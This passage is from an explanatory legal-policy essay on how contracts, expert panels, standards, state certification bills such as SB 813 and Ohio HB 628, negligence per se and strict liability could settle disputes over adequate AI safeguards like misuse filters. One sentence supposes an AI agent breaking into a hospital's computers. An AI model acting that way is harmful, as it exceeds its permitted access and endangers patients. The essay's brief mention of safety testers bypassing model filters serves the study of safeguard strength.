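After *Himawan*, Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Opines on the Meaning of “Commercially Reasonable Efforts”* (2024) suggested how companies could word such clauses. The simplest improvement is to name a specific benchmark. A pact could require a filter at least as hard to bypass as the one on a particular model on a particular date, when tested by a named body under published conditions. Velys was the benchmark for Johnson & Johnson. A fixed date would also stop a signatory from lowering the standard by weakening its own framework.

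Naming a yardstick in a contract is risky because courts may apply it even if it turns out to be a bad one. One of Alexion's milestones depended on whether patients' immune reactions affected how the drug moved through the body, "as evidenced by" a fall in a certain antibody. Experts on both sides agreed that scientists measure this by the drug's concentration in the blood. Zurn used the antibody anyway, because the parties had chosen it. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the milestones required a specific kind of regulatory clearance. After regulators closed that route for the robot's first approval, the trial judge treated a similar clearance as equivalent. LeGrow reversed this, reasoning that the companies could have foreseen the change and written the contract differently.

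Another option is expert determination, in which the parties appoint a specialist to give a binding answer to a defined technical question. Accountants often do this in disputes about the price of a business. Delaware's courts are willing to hold companies to agreements to settle disputes out of court. In February 2026, the state's Supreme Court held a seller to a narrow dispute clause covering earnout calculations, as McCarter & English's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Stillfront Midco AB* explains. A specialist could readily determine whether testers had bypassed a filter within seven hours. Expert determination is poorly suited to deciding whether the safeguards were reasonable, because one engineer, rather than a court, would then judge how much risk was acceptable.

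Expert determination would also be faster than litigation. Alexion's case began in 2020, and Zurn was still settling how to calculate the interest in an August 2026 letter ruling, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026). A developer might withdraw a model before a court had ruled on the model's safeguards.

A standing panel would suit a long-term pact better than an expert appointed after a dispute begins. Large construction projects often use such panels, whose members follow the work from the start. An AI panel could inspect each signatory's safeguards and record its opinion before the signatory releases a model, which would help keep hindsight from biasing a later decision. All the signatories would have to share the cost, so that no panel member depended on one company. Panel members without conflicts of interest would still be hard to find.

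The panel would also need to see evidence the signatories want to keep from one another. Details of a filter would help competitors, and would help criminals even more. Courts protect trade secrets by letting only outside lawyers and experts see them, and a pact could arrange similar access for the panel in advance. The pact should also set out what happens when a company withholds evidence, for example by letting the panel assume that withheld test results were unfavourable.

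### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If developers turned this proposal into a binding contract, a court or panel would have to decide whether a model had reached a limit and whether its safeguards were adequate.

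They suggested defining the limit in terms of perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Once the parties had agreed on the test text and scoring method, one expert could calculate the figure and another could check it.

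Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

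His objection would matter more in a binding pact than in a voluntary one. Companies with an informal understanding can agree that a model violates its spirit. Under a binding pact, the Delaware rulings suggest that a court would hold them to the number they wrote down, even if every expert testified that a permitted model was more dangerous than a prohibited one. A limit on training computation would have a similar defect, since Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A pact could use several measures and let a panel revise them, but it would have to give the panel that power expressly, because courts are reluctant to supply terms that the parties left for later agreement.

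"Adequate safeguards", by contrast, refers to the right thing, but experts would disagree about whether a developer had achieved it, and developers' own frameworks offer no common answer. In October, METR's reviewers said they thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because those models' capabilities were limited. A developer asking to pass a limit on capabilities could hardly rely on that reason, so it would need evidence about the safeguards themselves.

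The proposal has one large advantage over an ordinary efforts clause. In the Delaware cases, the sellers had to prove that the buyer had fallen short, so uncertainty helped the buyer. Under Altman and Brockman's condition, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it went ahead, and would have to wait if the experts were evenly divided. "Adequate" is no clearer than "reasonable", but a pact that puts the burden of proof on the developer can work with much weaker science, though it would sometimes hold back a safe model.

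Competition law might prevent the pact because it could delay better products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a delay agreed among leading rivals is an obvious target. A good motive may not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected their argument that price competition would endanger the public. Developers could defend a shared testing standard more easily than a shared limit on capabilities, and they would probably want Congress to grant an exemption before they agreed to such a limit.

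## Could standards, certification or strict liability do the work instead?

Developers can agree on a standard of care by contract, but most victims of an AI disaster would have no contract with the developer. Lawmakers could try to spare those victims a dispute between experts by adopting published standards, approving private certifiers, writing particular safeguards into law, or imposing strict liability, which would make developers pay however careful they were. Only strict liability removes the question of what reasonable care required, and experts could still disagree about other issues. The other options mostly move the question from a jury to a committee, an official or a legislature.

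### Formal standards

A court could compare a developer's safeguards with a published standard if the standard specified how good safeguards had to be. Most AI standards instead cover how a company should manage risk.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how to govern, map, measure and manage risk. It is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In October 2026, the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* called it the only generally recognised framework of its kind and reported that NIST was updating it. NIST's other guidance is more detailed. A 2024 supplement suggests about 200 actions for generative AI, and a draft on the misuse of powerful models, revised in January 2025, covers testing and safeguards before release. But a developer that follows all this guidance still has to decide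 how hard its filter should be to bypass.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI "management system". A company must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, choose controls and keep reviewing them. Outside auditors can certify that it has done so, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Two developers with very different filters could both qualify if each had chosen and reviewed its filter as required.

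The European Union comes closer to prescribing safeguards. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused. The code lists security measures in some detail. For misuse, it gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act let the European Commission begin fining developers a year later.

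Article 40 of the Act offers developers more certainty. If a developer follows a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, regulators must presume that the developer meets the requirements the standard covers. As of early December 2026, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models is known to exist, so frontier developers cannot yet use the presumption. The presumption would not stop victims from suing, because it concerns compliance with the Act.

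Standards bodies depend on agreement even more than courts do. California's chamber of commerce, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), said they bring together thousands of specialists "over many years to develop consensus standards". A jury has to decide a case even if the experts are split, but a standards committee can leave out a disputed threshold. Specialists largely agree on steps but not on thresholds, which is probably why the standards contain many steps and few thresholds.

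### Fathom's plan and the shrinking of SB 813

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for private verification of AI, thinks jurors are badly placed to decide what a company should have done perhaps ten years earlier in a "very messy and very nascent field". It wants experts to keep the standard of care up to date instead. Under its plan, a government sets the outcomes it wants and accredits competing "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). Developers may ask an IVO to check their products, and a product that passes earns a rebuttable presumption, which a court must accept unless the other side overcomes it.

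Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, which at first offered developers much more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains how the version of March 2025 would have worked:

1. A private body would send the state's attorney general a plan for auditing AI developers and reducing particular risks.
2. The attorney general would assess the plan, the body's staff and its independence from the industry, and could then approve the body for three years, but could not change the plan.
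3. The body would certify models and applications, and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.
4. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be a complete defence unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

The defence would have protected a developer's customers too. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving application but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the developer.

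At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version removed the presumption and created a state commission to approve the IVOs.

By June 2026 the commission also had to write two levels of standards. The lower level concerned compliance with state law. The higher level, the "advanced safety standard," was to include criteria for whether a model's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose and the likelihood and severity of harm. This version came closest to having experts define reasonable safeguards in advance, but the legislature dropped both the standard and the commission that summer.

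Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September 2026, along with another creating a state register of AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving IVOs, but developers don't have to hire one. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards.

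If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Industry custom has had roughly the same status since *The T.J. Hooper*. California's trial lawyers had told the senators in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence, so the final law gives developers little that they lacked. It may even help claimants, whose lawyers could show jurors an audit that went badly, because the clause refers to the audit having been performed and not to its result.

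### Ohio's stronger shield

Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, would protect developers much better. Maisva (2026), in *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, explains that the court would presume a defendant was not liable if an independent verification organization (IVO) had verified the model against the type of risk that injured the claimant. To overcome that presumption, the claimant would need "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct that caused the injury. The misconduct listed in the bill includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly discovered risks from it and ignoring the corrections it orders.

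The list does not include ordinary carelessness. Suppose an IVO verified a developer's protection against biological misuse without asking for the $20 million filter, and the developer was honest throughout. The victims would lose their case even if every expert at the trial agreed that the filter would have halved the risk.

| | Who approves the certifier | What the certifier checks | Effect on a victim's lawsuit |
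|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Attorney general | "Heightened care" and best practices | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, after the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general, under new rules on conflicts of interest | The same, for specific models and applications | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
| SB 813 as signed | Government Operations Agency | A model's risks; internal controls needed to comply with state law | Relevant but not conclusive |
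| Ohio HB 628 as introduced | Attorney general | Whether the developer has reduced particular risks to an acceptable level | Presumption against liability, which only clear proof of listed misconduct can overcome |

Ohio's bill would largely keep the experts' dispute out of court, but an IVO and the attorney general would have to settle it first. The IVO would have to define "acceptable levels" of risk reduction in its plan, and the attorney general would have to find the plan adequate. If one specialist thought a filter was essential and another thought it was nearly useless, the attorney general would be in the same position as a juror. The decision would at least come before any disaster, which avoids hindsight bias, and developers would know in advance what was required of them. But people harmed later would have had no chance to cross-examine anyone, because they could not have known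 they would be victims.

The bill had its third committee hearing on 17 March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The Transparency Coalition did not include the bill among the new state laws it described in October. It did include Virginia's law, which only tells a commission to study how the state might license IVOs.

In July, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that auditors will check whether developers have followed their own published standards. An auditor can do that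 without deciding what safeguards are reasonable, but a developer with weak standards could pass easily.

Two federal proposals are more ambitious. Under the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, licensed IVOs would assess the adequacy of each large developer's framework twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The FRONTIER Act would hold developers and competing IVOs to a single public standard, which Fathom describes as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". An IVO would then have to decide what "adequate" means, using the same evidence a court would have used to decide what "reasonable" means.

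### Can the certifiers be trusted?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers attract clients by lowering their standards. It also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself and expected only a handful of organisations to qualify. SB 813 now forbids an IVO to accept fees that depend on its findings. A developer may still pay its IVO at market rates, however, and can hire a different one next year if it finds the first too strict.

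Supporters can answer that a lenient IVO risks its licence, which Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke if a verified model caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent. That threat should work reasonably well for common harms but poorly for rare ones. If an IVO's future business is worth $50 million and leniency raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, leniency costs it an expected $500,000 a year, which the fees from one extra client might cover. The risk to an IVO's reputation is a weak deterrent for the same reason. Such a risk did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse as proof of what auditors stand to lose.

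Paying IVOs from a common fund would help more. Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, along with government funding, so that evaluators would not have to depend on any one developer.

Certification could also freeze safety practice too early. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that if following a standard protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to do better, and the field could "ossify" while much is still unknown. Fathom replies that IVOs can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. Under Ohio's bill, an IVO could change its plan as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to object. But between revisions, a verified developer would gain little extra legal protection from exceeding the current plan. California avoided this problem by offering no legal shield, but that gave developers little reason to volunteer.

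There may not be enough competent auditors for any of these schemes. Four business groups told California's legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", and Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) makes the same complaint about the Illinois act. New firms could fill that gap in a few years, but a lack of good tests would be harder to fix. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement about the key risks. A certificate can be no better than the tests behind it. It would be useful evidence if it stated that skilled testers failed to bypass a filter in seven hours, but a statement that the risk of catastrophe was acceptable would mostly record the certifier's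 opinion.

### Writing the safeguard into law

A legislature can also require a specific safeguard. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a statute can itself prove carelessness if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. States differ on how strong this proof is. California courts presume that the violator was careless unless it shows that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

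If a statute required every frontier model to have a filter that approved testers could not bypass in under seven hours, jurors would not need an expert to tell them whether a filter the testers bypassed in ten minutes was good enough. They might still need one to say whether a better filter would have stopped the criminal who misused the model.

Legislators can require safeguards to withstand seven hours of attack without a scientific consensus on that number, because a bill needs only a majority of votes. Similarly, nobody has to prove that 66 miles an hour is dangerous before fining a driver for exceeding 65. But the number may be wrong, and it will soon be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute bypassed one model's safeguards in ten minutes and those of another, released only six months later, in seven hours. A requirement based on the first model would soon have been far too low.

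Existing state laws contain few duties of this kind. SB 53 and the Illinois act mainly require developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. A late report will seldom cause an injury. A victim would have a stronger claim against a developer that promised a filter in its framework and then switched it off, and could argue that breaking the promise violated SB 53 and was therefore negligent. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on that argument. In Illinois, a developer would reply that legislators did not mean victims to rely on the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. SB 813 rules out the argument for its own standards, because it creates no liability "solely" for failing to meet one.

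### Why strict liability needs no standard of care

Under strict liability, the court does not need to define a standard of care. Weil argues for applying strict liability to AI, partly because negligence law leaves strangers to bear risks that a court considers reasonable. In 2024, Choi favoured strict liability for the period before AI became essential.

If the developer's own engineers agree with the victims' expert that the disputed filter would lower the risk of disaster from 2% to 1%, buying it for $20 million saves an expected $50 million in damages. If they agree with the other expert, it saves an expected $5 million, and the developer won't buy it. No court has to decide which estimate is right. The developer, which has the best evidence, chooses the safeguard and pays if it chose badly.

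Negligence law may discourage developers from researching poorly understood risks, and Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability as one solution. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to learn more about those risks. A strictly liable developer would also consider precautions that a court might never examine, such as training a less capable model or delaying its release.

Strict liability does not correct a developer's mistaken estimate of risk before the harm occurs. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. The companies most eager to release models may be those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". Disagreement among experts would then become disagreement among developers, and the most optimistic developers would act first.

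Courts probably won't adopt strict liability for AI on their own. They apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, which they identify by considering how large the risks are, how far care can reduce them, and how common and valuable the activity is. Experts would disagree about the first two. Courts are also reluctant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous, and usually do not apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous product has left its control.

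A legislature could impose the rule by statute. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, came close to doing so, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). It would have made even very careful developers pay non-users injured by a model's conduct, if that conduct would be negligent or intentional in a human. Jurors would then face the familiar question of whether a person should have acted that way. They would not need a safety specialist to answer it if, for example, an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers.

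The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also does not require victims to prove fault. But they must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people were entitled to expect. Experts could easily end up arguing about the missing filter again to settle that question.

### What strict liability leaves unsolved

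To prove causation under strict liability, victims would still have to show that the model made a difference, but not that a missing filter would have stopped the criminal. A biologist might testify about whether the criminal could have built a biological weapon from textbooks or with another company's model. Some victims would never bring a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved.

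A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the example were worth only $1 billion, the filter would save it an expected $10 million in damages (1% of $1 billion), so it would not spend $20 million on the filter. The purchase would make sense only if the developer had more than $2 billion in assets. The largest developers are worth far more than that, but a severe pandemic could cost more than any company owns, and judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability even when the defendant could pay.

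Weil's solution is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that releasing a model carried a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $1 billion, and that one such release in ten led to a smaller accident for which victims could sue. The developer would have to pay $10 billion in punitive damages for each of those accidents to cover the expected harm. If the chance of catastrophe was really 0.01%, the punitive damages should be $1 billion. A court would therefore need expert evidence on the probability of a catastrophe, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

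Lawmakers could instead make developers buy insurance. An insurer does not need experts to agree, because it can set a premium using its own estimate of the risk and bear the loss if the premium is too low. It could charge more to a developer with a weak filter. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers normally cap what they will pay and may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure, a concern that Anthropic has raised with its investors. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments made reactor operators carry insurance but also capped their liability. A similar cap would let AI developers ignore any losses above it.

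Strict liability could also keep useful models off the market, because a developer would pay for all the harm but collect only some of the benefit. A model might earn its developer $300 million, give the public another $2 billion in benefits the developer cannot charge for, and cause $400 million of expected harm to strangers. The developer would expect to lose $100 million by releasing it and would probably hold it back, although the public would be much better off with it. Negligence law would let the developer release the model without paying for accidents that reasonable care could not prevent, but a court would then need experts to say what reasonable care was.
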